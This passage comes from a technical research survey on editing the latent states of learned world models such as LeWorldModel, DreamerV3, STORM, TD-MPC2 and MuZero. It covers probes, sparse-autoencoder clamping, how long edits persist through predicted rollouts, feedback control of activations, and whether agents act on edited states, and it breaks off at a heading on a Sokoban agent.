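Clamping sparse-autoencoder features failed for every variable. Kabeli trained an autoencoder with 768 features on 15,000 activations and ranked the features by how well they predicted each variable. Of the top five features for the block's vertical position, only two tracked it more closely than any other variable. The other three mainly tracked the block's horizontal position or its distance from the arm. Switching off the "vertical position" features changed other variables more than the vertical position. Larger autoencoders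 and clamping several features at once didn't help, even though some autoencoders reconstructed the activations with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99.

Kabeli did not use the predictor, so all these results come from readouts of the encoder's output. Even the successful arm edits do not show that LeWorldModel would predict a different future.

### Readable early, editable late

A linear probe could read the block's horizontal position with an R² of 0.73 after the first of the encoder's 12 layers, compared with about 0.20 for a network with random weights. But when Kabeli ran the editing methods at every layer, selectivity stayed near its random baseline until layer 9 and jumped at layer 10.

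Kabeli suspects that LeWorldModel's Gaussian regulariser causes the editable directions to lie nearer the output. A simpler explanation is the location of the readout. According to Maes and colleagues, the model computes the latent state by applying a small projection to a single summary token from the last layer. An early edit must pass through several more layers of attention than a late one before it reaches that token, and those layers may weaken it or mix it with other information.

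BERT shows a similar pattern. The linear method AlterRep was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12, and nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9. Distance between the layer edited and the layer read cannot explain this, because Canby and colleagues read each edit at the layer where they made it. Nonlinear edits might likewise work better in the early layers of LeWorldModel, but Kabeli didn't try them.

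### Does the training data explain the block?

Kabeli attributes the problem to the training data, in which the arm often moves while the block stays still, but the block never moves without the arm. Nothing in the data therefore required the encoder to separate the block's movement from the arm's, and "no inference-time intervention can recover" the separation.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives good evidence that correlated data can have this effect. It examines 4,260 models designed to give each variable its own coordinate and finds that they fail to separate variables that are correlated in training. But it also shows that the mixed coordinates can be realigned after training with very few labels, which counts against Kabeli's stronger claim that the separation is permanently lost.

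LeWorldModel's encoder also processes one frame at a time, so its input shows where the arm and the block are but not whether the block moved alone. The correlation between their positions across frames therefore matters, not whether they move together. According to *Back to the Features* (2025), both start from random positions in Push-T, so the arm can be in the same place in two episodes while the block is in different places. However, the training set consists of noisy replays of expert demonstrations and may contain far fewer distinct starting positions than its roughly 20,000 episodes.

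The readout heads are another reason to doubt the strong claim. In the one-number example, reading both positions with an R² of 0.984 would require a correlation of about 0.97 between them, so the arm would have to stay almost on top of the block. LeWorldModel's state has 192 numbers, and Kabeli moved the arm without moving the block much, so the state very probably distinguishes the two.

Correlated data can spoil an edit even when the state keeps both positions perfectly. Take a state of two uncorrelated numbers with a variance of 1, the kind of distribution that LeWorldModel's regulariser aims for, and let the positions in pixels from the centre be:

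$$a = 100\,z_1, \qquad b = 25\,z_1 + 43.3\,z_2$$

The arm ranges twice as widely as the block, and their correlation is 0.5. Steering along the arm's weights moves the arm by 100 pixels and the block by 25, a ratio of 4. Steering along the block's weights until the block has moved 100 pixels also moves the arm by 100, a ratio of 1. Kabeli found the same asymmetry, but here the block can be moved without the arm, by raising $z_2$ alone. An inverted probe that includes both positions would give that edit.

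The example is made up, and the activations that Kabeli edited can't match it exactly, because ridge weights and a difference of means would point in the same direction in the example, whereas ridge did clearly better than the difference of means in the experiment. The example shows only that Kabeli could be right about the cause and still wrong that nothing can be done with the trained model.

Some explanations do not involve the encoder. Kabeli doesn't report training the readout heads on frames with independent positions, as Canby and colleagues did with their probes. If the arm's head relies partly on the block, its output will show the arm moving whenever the block moves. The choice of donor frames could also matter. Matching the block's angle fixed the arm edits, and block edits may likewise need donors with a matching arm position. The block is also large and close to the arm in all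 ten test frames, so patching the tokens that cover it could easily disturb the arm.

An investigator could run a quick test without new training by placing the block somewhere else in the simulator, keeping the arm fixed, and encoding both versions of the frame. The difference between the two encodings is, by construction, an edit that changes only the block in that frame. If the heads' outputs still indicate that the arm moved, the problem is in the encoder or the heads. If they don't, a selective edit exists, and the remaining question is whether one vector works for many frames.

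To test the data explanation, Kabeli proposes fine-tuning the encoder on frames in which the arm and block are placed independently. If the explanation is right, block edits should then become more selective. A second copy of the encoder would need the same amount of extra training on ordinary frames, to rule out an effect of the extra training alone. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for world-model research, already includes Push-T data from a random policy. Arm and block positions may be less correlated in these data than in expert play, but the block still moves only when the arm moves it.

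### Training on objects and on interventions

Changing how the model learns might make its variables easier to edit. C-JEPA, an object-based model by Nam and colleagues, takes its object vectors, called slots, from a frozen encoder. During training, it hides some objects' slots at every past time step except the first, and the predictor must infer the missing states from the other objects. On CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. According to *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), masking raised planning success on Push-T from 60.67% to 88.67%.

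C-JEPA continued each video as it was, and a separate network learned to answer the counterfactual questions from these rollouts, so the counterfactual score doesn't come from editing a slot. Masking also can't make the slots more separate, because the encoder that produces them is frozen. Nam and colleagues state that by "causal" they mean stable predictive dependencies and do not claim to identify the true causal variables.

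Masking changes what the predictor sees, whereas Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, change what happens in the simulator. They save the simulator's complete state and run it twice, once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, including the random noise, so the difference between the two futures is the effect of the action:

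$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}$$

The training loss penalises errors in the predicted difference. Resani and Shi fine-tuned LeWorldModel on 10,000 such pairs from Push-T and compared it with a copy that saw the same pairs as ordinary examples. Learning from the differences reduced the error in the predicted effect by 28.4%.

That error is a distance in latent space. The gain in physical terms was less consistent. When the action sequences came from natural expert play in both training and testing, the error in the block's predicted displacement fell by 13.5%. With the original training pairs, it rose by 3% on new test pairs in which the block moved. In a different task, two latent directions accounted for about 99.8% of the physical error. A small latent distance can therefore come with a large physical side effect, which is a good reason to measure selectivity in positions and angles.

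Do-JEPA's paired runs do not meet the requirement in Kabeli's explanation either. They start from the same arrangement and differ in what the arm does, so the block still moves only when the arm pushes it.

### When actions are enough to separate the variables

*I Act Therefore I Am* proves that a JEPA can, under certain conditions, give each causal variable its own coordinate. If the true variables are $s_1, \dots, s_d$, the learned coordinates are:

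$$z_i = r_i\big(s_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The permutation $\pi$ lets the variables appear in any order, and each invertible function $r_i$ can rescale its own variable, possibly nonlinearly. One coordinate might contain the block's position cubed, but not a mixture of the block's position and the arm's. An engineer would still need a few labels to find which coordinate holds a given variable and how it is scaled.

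The proof assumes that each variable's next value depends on the previous state, the action and its own independent noise. The image must reveal every variable, so velocity can't be one of them if the image is a single still frame. For $d$ variables, there must also be $2d + 1$ actions that affect the variables' next values in sufficiently different ways, so a scene with five variables needs 11. Finally, training must reach the optimum of a particular objective, which rewards accurate prediction and keeps the states spread out.

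The condition on actions is hard to meet in Push-T. When the arm is out of reach of the block, no action affects the block, so comparing actions gives no information about it. This is common. Resani and Shi drew 5,000 short action sequences at random from the experts' actions, and only 6.5% of them moved the block noticeably.

*I Act Therefore I Am* scores a latent state by pairing each coordinate with a true variable and averaging the correlations. In simulations that met the assumptions, this score rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. The trained version of the method, A-JEPA, also scored higher than LeWorldModel in four visual environments, including Push-T. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, PLDM, an earlier JEPA, scored only 0.485, although a nonlinear probe could read the environment's state from its latent state with an R² of 0.989. PLDM's latent state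 therefore contained the variables but did not keep them separate. If the true variables are correlated with each other, however, the score gives a coordinate partial credit for following the wrong one.

If each variable had its own coordinate, it would be easy to choose an edit, but the model might still respond incorrectly. The theorem guarantees the learned transition only for states that occur in the data, so it doesn't cover an edit that moves the block to a position it never has in the data when the arm is where it is.

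### Separating groups of variables

CausalDreamer more modestly re-encodes the latent state of a pretrained, Dreamer 4-style world model into four groups, according to whether the agent can control the information and whether it matters for reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the action as input, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups.

Jha and colleagues tested the separation by rendering the same simulator states with two backgrounds. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the latent state fell in the groups that should not matter for reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original state. The average planning score on familiar tasks rose from 0.175 to 0.199, where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

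They changed the image, so the result shows where the encoder puts background information but not what happens when someone edits a group. Editing a "reward-irrelevant" group could still change the predicted reward, because the prediction model takes all four groups as input. The groups are also too coarse for Kabeli's problem, since an arm and the block it pushes would probably both fall in the controllable, reward-relevant group.

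The main experiments on C-JEPA, Do-JEPA, A-JEPA and CausalDreamer measure prediction, planning or the arrangement of the state. None of them edits one variable in a trained model's latent state and checks whether the others change. C-JEPA's slots would make this test fairly simple. An investigator could replace the block's slots with those from another episode, leave the arm's slots alone, and run the predictor. They could then compare its predictions with a simulator run that starts from the same combination of arm and block.

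## Whether an edit lasts through the predicted future

An edit can change exactly one variable in a latent state and still be useless for planning if its effect disappears two predictions later. Unlike an image classifier, which is finished once it outputs a label, a world model uses each prediction as the input to the next, so an edit at one step can affect every later step. The transition may preserve the change, weaken it, amplify it or turn it into a change in something else. Persistence is how much of an edit's intended effect remains in later predictions after editing stops.

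### How a change moves through a rollout

The toy model with a position and a velocity shows why edits of different variables behave differently. Its transition is $p' = p + v$ and $v' = v$. In an autonomous rollout, raising the position by 3 makes every later position 3 higher. Raising the velocity by 1 does not change the current position, but the position after $k$ steps is $k$ higher.

New observations change this. Suppose that after each step the encoder sees the real scene and corrects half of the error in the position, but none of the error in the velocity. The change in position is then:

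| Edit | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| position +3, autonomous | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| velocity +1, autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| position +3, with observations | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| velocity +1, with observations | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

An edit's effect should therefore sometimes shrink. If the camera shows the block on the left, the encoder should gradually undo an edit that put it on the right. Even in an autonomous rollout, some changes should fade, since a pendulum with friction comes to rest at the same place wherever it started. Others should change form. For example, a ball that starts further right may hit a wall earlier. A test should compare the effect at each later step with what the simple causal model predicts for that step, not with the size of the original edit.

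For small edits, Yao and colleagues describe the process with a linear approximation. If $\delta_0$ is the initial change to the state and $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the transition at step $h$, the change after $h$ steps is:

$$\delta_h \approx J_{h-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0$$

In the toy model every $J$ is the same matrix, and its $k$-th power gives the growth described above:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

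An edit fades geometrically if every step shrinks all changes by at least a fixed factor, but it grows if it lies along a direction that expands. The approximation requires a smooth transition, so it doesn't cover the jumps that occur when DreamerV3 samples a different code.

The formula also shows why the next frame is a poor guide to the best edit. Adding 1 to the position and adding 1 to the velocity are edits of equal length. In the edited state, the position edit moves the object by 1 and the velocity edit doesn't move it. Averaged over the next eight predictions, the position edit moves it by 1 and the velocity edit by 4.5.

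### One edit followed by twelve predictions

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited a model once and did not intervene again. Their simulated world contains two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. The model has a recurrent state of 192 numbers and receives the discs' positions and velocities as slightly noisy numbers instead of images. Each request specifies a change to one velocity component of one disc at step 7, such as a change of 0.132 in its horizontal velocity, with everything else at that moment unchanged.

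Half of the training data consisted of trajectories with such a change. Liu and Chen first gave the model an observation containing the new velocity and checked that its next 12 predictions matched the simulator. Without this check, a failed latent edit could have meant that the model was unable to predict the requested future at all.

They then built the edit in four steps:

1. For 1,024 training pairs, they subtracted the model's state after the ordinary observation from its state after the changed observation.
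2. A singular value decomposition of these differences gave the $r$ perpendicular directions that account for most of their squared length. These directions form the matrix $U_r$, which Liu and Chen call a low-rank carrier.
3. They fitted a linear map with a constant term from 12 numbers to $r$ coefficients $c$. Eight of the inputs are the discs' current positions and velocities, and four specify the requested change.
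4. In a new case, they added the result to the state once, $z^* = z + U_r c$, and let the model predict 12 steps without observations or further edits.

Once fitted, this editor works without an activation from the desired situation. It still needs the discs' true positions and velocities, which a simulator can supply but a robot's camera cannot.

Liu and Chen tested ranks from 1 to 32 on three trained copies of the model. To pass, the predictions had to show the requested change, leave unaffected variables unchanged and remain physically valid. They had to pass separately in cases without a collision and in cases where the edit altered a trajectory with a later collision. Ranks 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 was the lowest tested rank to pass in at least two copies.

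For the replication, they fixed all settings and trained three new copies from different random seeds. Each copy received its own directions and its own map. These are the shares of test cases that met all the criteria:

| New copy | No collision | Later collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three copies passed, the minimum Liu and Chen had set in advance for the replication. The third fell short in the cases without a collision. Random edits of the same length passed in none of the copies. The directions and map fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three copies. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's readout because the scores come from the model's own predictions long after the edit.

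The same editor could change both velocity components of a disc at once, although neither the model nor the map had seen such a request in training. The median success rate over three copies was 90.1%, compared with 97.0% when the model received the changed observation directly. For a double request, a linear map essentially adds its outputs for the two single requests, so this works best if the model's state also responds additively.

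To measure additivity, Liu and Chen compared the state change caused by a double request with the sum of the two single changes. Their error score ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2. The median error was 0.858 for models trained only on ordinary trajectories, 0.624 for models also trained on single changes, and 0.495 for models trained on double changes too. Training on counterfactuals may therefore make a state easier to edit, although not every copy followed the trend. Liu and Chen did not test the editor on the models trained only on ordinary trajectories, so it is unknown whether a world model trained in the usual way would respond as well.

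### Why rank 4 is not the dimension of the state

The rank of 4 probably reflects the requests more than the model. A request can change any of four numbers, the two velocity components of each disc. If each had its own direction in the state, the measured differences would span four dimensions however large the state was. Liu and Chen did not test rank 3, so 4 is the smallest sufficient rank only among those they tried.

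The edit's effect also leaves the four directions quickly. Using linear approximations of the model's dynamics, Liu and Chen estimated that only 1.6% to 2.8% of its strength stays there after one step, compared with 2.1% for an effect spread evenly over all 192 dimensions. The four directions are therefore not a self-contained state. The rest of the state carries the effect forward, much as a velocity edit in the toy model becomes a change in position. Although the four directions are a good place to write an edit, reading only them at later steps would miss most of its effect.

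Liu and Chen's test of position edits failed. They requested shifts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in one disc's position, and the edited rollouts met the accuracy criteria in all three copies, but so did rollouts with a random edit or no edit. The criteria were evidently too loose to detect shifts of this size, so a study without a no-edit control could have reported a success. A shift of 0.20 stays at 0.20 until something collides, whereas the largest velocity change in the main experiment moves a disc by 0.79 over the 12 steps. The position edits also failed the comparison with edits aimed at the wrong disc. Liu and Chen acknowledge that these results don't show that position can't be edited.

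### How much of a correction survives in image-predicting models

The discs are simple and the model receives their coordinates directly, whereas Yao and colleagues measured persistence in three models that predict images, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. They used Crafter, Cartpole and CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. Their test set has 229 events (moments at which to edit) from 133 different episodes or levels. As before, they apply the edit to the fifth predicted frame (step 0), and the model then predicts eight more frames on its own.

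For each frame, the score $q$ measures correctly predicted tiles in Crafter, the overlap between the predicted and real cart and pole in Cartpole, and correctly predicted terrain in CoinRun, so points are not comparable between tasks. Immediate semantic gain (ISG) and sustained semantic gain (SSG) compare the edited rollout with the matching unedited one:

$$\text{ISG} = q_0^{\text{edited}} - q_0^{\text{unedited}}, \qquad \text{SSG} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\left(q_h^{\text{edited}} - q_h^{\text{unedited}}\right)$$

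One CoinRun event shows why both the edited and unedited rollouts are necessary. Patching STORM with the activation from the real frame raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4% at the edited step. Eight steps later, the edited rollout was still almost 9 points more accurate than the unedited one, at 70.0% compared with 61.3%. The edited rollout alone would suggest that the patch no longer had any effect, because accuracy had fallen below its pre-edit level of 72.2%. Yao and colleagues chose this event because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline. Its immediate gain of 24 points is about four times STORM's average in CoinRun.

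They originally planned to include Breakout, but dropped it because a detector found the ball in only 5% of STORM's predicted frames and none of DreamerV3's, compared with 86% of DIAMOND's. An edit to the ball's position cannot visibly last if the predicted frames don't show the ball.

The table below gives the average gains in points. The last column gives the gain, with a 95% interval, for whichever of the ten fitted editors did best over the next eight frames.

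| Model and task | Reference patch, edited frame | Reference patch, next eight frames | Best fitted editor, next eight frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.61) |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.58) |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 (0.78 to 3.76) |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 (−0.12 to 0.76) |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 (2.81 to 3.63) |
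| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 (0.02 to 0.84) |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 (1.07 to 3.12) |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 (0.26 to 1.04) |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 (0.16 to 0.74) |

The reference patch improved later predictions in all nine settings, and its interval excluded zero each time. All three models can therefore carry a good correction forward for at least eight steps. In six settings, the average later gain was smaller than the immediate one. But in Cartpole, DIAMOND's gain grew from 5.97 points at the edited frame to 12.71 at the eighth step. A gain can grow because the unedited rollout gets worse, even if the edited one doesn't improve.

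How well an edit lasts also depends on the actions that follow it. STORM's sustained gain in Crafter was 2.24 points when the later actions varied little and 4.81 when they varied more. An edit can also improve later frames even if it makes the edited frame worse. The DreamerV3 patch taken from images eight steps too old did this, improving the next eight frames by 0.42 points on average, about a third of the gain from an up-to-date patch.

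### Why the fitted editors gained so little

The last column of the table overstates the performance of the fitted editors because it shows the best of ten, chosen after seeing the results. The 95% interval for the sustained gain includes zero in 61 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task. It lies entirely above zero in 25, seven of them from DreamerV3 in Cartpole, and entirely below zero in four.

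The sustained gain was lower on the test data than on the validation data in 68 of the 90 combinations, and in 25 of those it changed from a benefit to a harm. One probe-based editor for DIAMOND in Crafter went from a gain of 4.63 points to a loss of 1.06. Some decline was to be expected, because Yao and colleagues had used the validation score to choose the strength of each edit, and Crafter had only six validation events.

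Which editor is best also depends on when one measures. In four of the nine settings, the editor with the largest gain at the first step after the edit was not the one with the largest average gain over eight steps. (This comparison includes an eleventh editor, described below.)

Over the next eight frames, DreamerV3 in Cartpole remained the one exception, with LoReFT gaining 3.22 points and the reference patch 0.92. The length of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because the patch gained only 1.18 points when Yao and colleagues rescaled it to LoReFT's length, and a random edit of that length gained 0.24. LoReFT's advantage appeared with all three sets of random draws and was still growing at the eighth step. But the no-change test had already shown that LoReFT was not making the requested change here, so the lasting gain comes from a general repair. That repair may correct a systematic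 error in DreamerV3's predictions that a patch from a single real frame leaves in place.

Two probe-based editors give better evidence of a lasting edit that follows the request. The first, tested on DIAMOND in CoinRun, combines the probe's directions after scaling each to length one. It improved the next eight frames by 2.25 points, and made them 1.11 points worse when the request was for no change. The second is the inverted probe on STORM in Crafter, which had also passed the no-change test. Both have a clear effect on the eight-step average, but the interval at the eighth step alone includes zero, so the effect may be gone by then.

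### Which part of the state carries the edit

To trace the route of an edit, Yao and colleagues returned one part of the state to its unedited value one step after the edit and let the rollout continue. If the later gain disappears, that part was carrying it. DIAMOND has no recurrent memory and predicts from its four latest frames, so the parts in its case are the newest frame and the three before it. These are results for the reference patch, with gains averaged over steps 9 to 24:

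| Model and task | Gain left alone | Newest frame or stochastic state restored | Older frames or memory restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, nearly all of the edit's effect passes through the newest frame. In DreamerV3, the edit changed only the stochastic state $z_t$, but its effect passes through the recurrent memory $h_t$ because $h_{t+1}$ depends on $z_t$. Once the edited $z_t$ has entered the memory, replacing the next stochastic state makes little difference. In STORM, restoring either the stochastic state or the transformer's stored history removes about half of the gain.

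Restoring one part mixes an edited state with an unedited one, a combination the model might never produce by itself. This mismatch could account for some of the lost gain. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the test in three settings with random edits of the same length. The loss was clearly larger for the real edit than for the random edits in 5 of 12 comparisons, including DreamerV3's memory and both parts of STORM in Cartpole. The route is well supported in Cartpole and more tentative elsewhere.

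Writing directly to $h_t$ might make an edit to DreamerV3 last longer. Yao and colleagues suggest editing the parts that carry corrections but have not tried this with DreamerV3.

### Training an editor on later predictions

LoReFT learns from the error in the edited frame alone, so nothing in its training rewards an effect that lasts. Yao and colleagues also trained a version, Delayed LoReFT, on the four frames after the edit:

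$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \ell\big(\hat{o}_{t+k},\, o_{t+k}\big)$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+k}$ is the predicted frame $k$ steps after the edit, $o_{t+k}$ is the real one, and $\ell$ is the squared difference between their pixels. The world model stays frozen, and training backpropagates the error through its transitions to the editor.

Delayed LoReFT beat ordinary LoReFT in three of nine settings on the edited frame, in five over the next eight frames, and in six over steps 17 to 24. The clearest improvement was for DIAMOND in Cartpole, where the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. Elsewhere the results are weaker than the counts suggest. For example, one of the six late improvements is for STORM in Crafter, where the average effect was still negative and only moved from -1.88 points to -1.63. The edited frame can also get worse, because the training loss ignores it. In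 CoinRun, Delayed LoReFT made DIAMOND's edited frame 8.67 points worse, and the following frames were worse too.

Delayed LoReFT's edits also seem not to depend on the request. Yao and colleagues report its sustained gain in six settings when the request is for no change, and in all six it equals the gain with the real request to two decimal places. Each event in their training data has only one real future, so an editor can reduce its error by learning a general correction, without distinguishing one request from another. In the data that Liu and Chen used, the requested change can be positive or negative, so a map that didn't use the request could not predict the right coefficients. An editor for counterfactuals probably needs training both on later frames and on several possible futures from the same state, because the two address different problems.

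### A change that persists without affecting predictions

A change can also last in the state without affecting the predictions. Suppose the toy model has another number $u$, which follows $u' = 0.95u$ and is not used by any other part of the model. Ten steps after an edit of $u$, 60% of the change remains and a probe can detect it, but every predicted position is the same as it would be without the edit.

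Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, may have found a direction of this kind in a small DreamerV3, trained to swing up a pole on a cart. Its memory $h_t$ has 256 numbers. Aadithiyan uses "confusion" for a run of steps at which the model's predictions differ unusually strongly from what it then observes, as measured by the KL divergence. A linear probe learned to tell from $h_t$ whether the divergence was above its median. The probe's output largely followed a discounted count of recent steps with a high divergence, with an R² of 0.80:

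$$C_t = \sum_i 0.95^i\; \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{KL}_{t-i} > \text{median}\big]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A difficult step ten steps ago counts 60% as much as a current one.

Aadithiyan then removed the component of $h_t$ along the probe's direction. The probe's score fell by 0.586, compared with an average change of 0.001 for 50 random directions. This immediate drop was expected because the direction came from the same probe. Later readings are more informative because the recurrent network has updated the memory by then. After 1, 5 and 10 steps, 81%, 60% and 50% of the effect remained, far more than random edits produced.

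In a second version, Aadithiyan avoided an artificial value by replacing the component with its value from a similar real state that had the opposite level of confusion. This time 92%, 79% and 70% of the effect remained. The memory clearly carries the change forward, but the two edits fade at different rates, so they only loosely support the claim that the decay matches the 0.95 in the formula.

The evidence for any effect on the predictions is missing. Removing the direction did not change how far imagined rollouts drifted from reality, or how well the model reconstructed the next observation, any more than random edits did. Across five separately trained copies, the effect on the probe appeared in all five and an effect on next-step error in none. (Equal errors don't prove that the predictions were identical, but they give no reason to think they differed.)

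Aadithiyan nevertheless calls the direction "causally load-bearing", partly because removing it changed 82% of decisions about whether to request a real observation, while random edits changed 25%. These decisions come from a threshold Aadithiyan applied to the probe's output, not from DreamerV3's own actor, so they are another measurement of the probe.

### Correcting repeatedly

If an edit fades, an engineer can keep renewing it. Suppose the toy model's observations remove half of any position error at each step, and the engineer wants to hold the position 3 higher. Adding 3 at every step overshoots, because the change grows from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and eventually to almost 6. Measuring how much of the change is left and adding only the missing 1.5 holds it at 3.

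This is feedback control. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, apply it to world action models, which predict both future video and a robot's actions. They want to counteract disturbances such as a shifted camera, an unusual starting position of the gripper, or image noise. They run the model on clean and disturbed versions of the same inputs, take the differences between the activations, and reduce these to a few directions. A controller then measures how far the current activation is from a target along the clean-versus-disturbed direction, and chooses corrections $u_k$ that keep this total low:

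$$\sum_k \left(\delta z_k^{\top} Q\, \delta z_k + u_k^{\top} R\, u_k\right)$$

Here $\delta z_k$ is the deviation from the target, the matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for deviations, and the matrix $R$ sets the penalty for large corrections. If the dynamics are roughly linear near the current activation, the best correction is proportional to the deviation, $u_k = -K_k\,\delta z_k$. This standard method is the linear quadratic regulator. Its correction shrinks as the deviation shrinks, whereas a fixed steering vector applies the same correction even after the activation reaches the target.

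The index $k$ counts layers of the network, not moments in the environment. The models generate their output by removing noise in several passes, and the controller acts from layer to layer within each pass. Hong and colleagues report that the controller made two models, Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, more robust than they were without steering or with changed prompts. In a third model, LingBot-VA, a linear boundary barely separated clean from disturbed activations, and steering had little effect. These results show that feedback can help while it is running, but they do not measure persistence, because an active controller can hide how quickly the model would lose the change on its own.

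## Whether the agent acts on the edited state

An edit to the latent state can correct every frame of a predicted future without changing the agent's action. Whether the action changes depends on whether the agent uses a learned policy, as Dreamer does, or a planner, as LeWorldModel does.

Suppose an engineer edits the position of a block. Dreamer's actor might read the position from a copy that the edit did not touch, like the actor with the button in the toy model. The action would then be wrong even though the imagined future is right. In LeWorldModel, the edit can change the action only through the rollouts. Even if the rollouts change, the action stays the same when the scores of all candidate sequences shift equally, because their ranking does not change.

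### Telling the two routes apart

TD-MPC2 is useful for comparing the routes because it contains both. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) describes it as having a policy prior, which is a network that proposes actions from the latent state, and a planner that searches in latent space. The planner samples and refines action sequences as LeWorldModel's does, but it looks for the highest predicted return instead of a goal state. In the original version of the method, *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), the policy adds its own sequences to the sample, and the planner scores them with the rest.

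An investigator could therefore give the edited state to one part and the original state to the other:

| Policy proposals start from | Planner scores sequences from | What a changed action would show |
|---|---|---|
| edited state | original state | the policy's proposals can redirect the agent by themselves |
| original state | edited state | the rollouts can redirect the agent by themselves |
| edited state | edited state | the combined effect of an ordinary edit |

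The reference is the action that the same agent takes after the investigator has really moved the block in the simulator. With $a_0$ for the action without an edit, $a_{\text{true}}$ for the action in the changed simulator and $a$ for the action after the edit, the recovery rate from activation patching becomes:

$$\text{action recovery} = \frac{(a - a_0)\cdot(a_{\text{true}} - a_0)}{\lVert a_{\text{true}} - a_0 \rVert^2}$$

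In an invented example, the arm moves at +0.8 without an edit and at −0.8 when the block has really moved. If editing only the policy's copy gives +0.6, the recovery is 0.125. If editing only the rollouts' copy gives −0.4, the recovery is 0.75, so most of the effect runs through the rollouts.

The comparison needs the usual controls (shared random draws and random edits of the same length) and some cases in which moving the block should not change the action. According to *Dream-MPC* (2026), TD-MPC2's planner starts each search from its previous solution, shifted by one step. That solution was for the unedited scene and could bias the new one towards it, so the investigator should clear it in all conditions. At the next time step the camera shows the block in its old place again, so only the first action gives a clean comparison, unless the block is out of view.

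For the other two agents, part of the result of this experiment is known in advance. LeWorldModel has no policy to edit. A trained Dreamer does not run rollouts when it acts, so editing only the start of a rollout can't affect its action. In Dreamer, it is more useful to compare giving the edited state only to the actor, which can change the current action, with giving it only to the memory update, which can change only later actions.

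### No direct test so far

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to set a named variable in the latent state of Dreamer, TD-MPC2, MuZero or a joint-embedding planner and compare the agent's action with the one it takes when the environment itself is changed.

Several studies come close to testing whether an agent acts on a specific edit to its latent state. Yao and colleagues edited DreamerV3 and STORM but held the actions fixed to measure predictions. Liu and Chen's disc model has no agent that chooses actions, and Kabeli read the encoder's output without running LeWorldModel's planner. The edits by Benfeghoul and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues improved agents' behavior, but neither set a named variable to a requested value.

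An edit that corrects the rollout may not correct the action. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 can earn high rewards despite inaccurate latent rollouts, and suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for the inaccuracy.

### MuZero

MuZero also has both routes. It chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and explores the promising branches further. The latent state at the root of the tree feeds the policy head, which suggests moves to explore, and the transition, which computes the states below it.

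The contents of that state are less certain than in Dreamer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training makes the model predict rewards, values and the improved policy that the search produces. The state need not correspond to a physical situation or contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Kim places such models at the most compressed end of a scale, where the state drops any structure not needed for the optimal value. The state may therefore lack a variable that an engineer wants to edit, as with TD-MPC2.

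Interpretability research on MuZero has mostly examined the latent states without editing them. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that situations the agent can easily reach from one another lie close together in the latent space, and that predicted states often drift from the states the encoder computes for the same situations. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added observation reconstruction and a consistency objective to MuZero's training and studied the agent in 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. The latent states were better in the board games than in Atari, and planning could correct some of the transition's errors.

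These findings make MuZero a difficult target for edits. If planning can compensate for the transition's errors, it may also compensate for an edit deep in the tree, which affects only the branches below it. Copying an encoder state into such a position could also be off-distribution because of the drift. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that the model becomes less accurate as the policy under evaluation departs from the one that collected the data, and a counterfactual edit may well represent a situation that the agent's policy rarely reaches.

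### Redirecting a Sokoban agent

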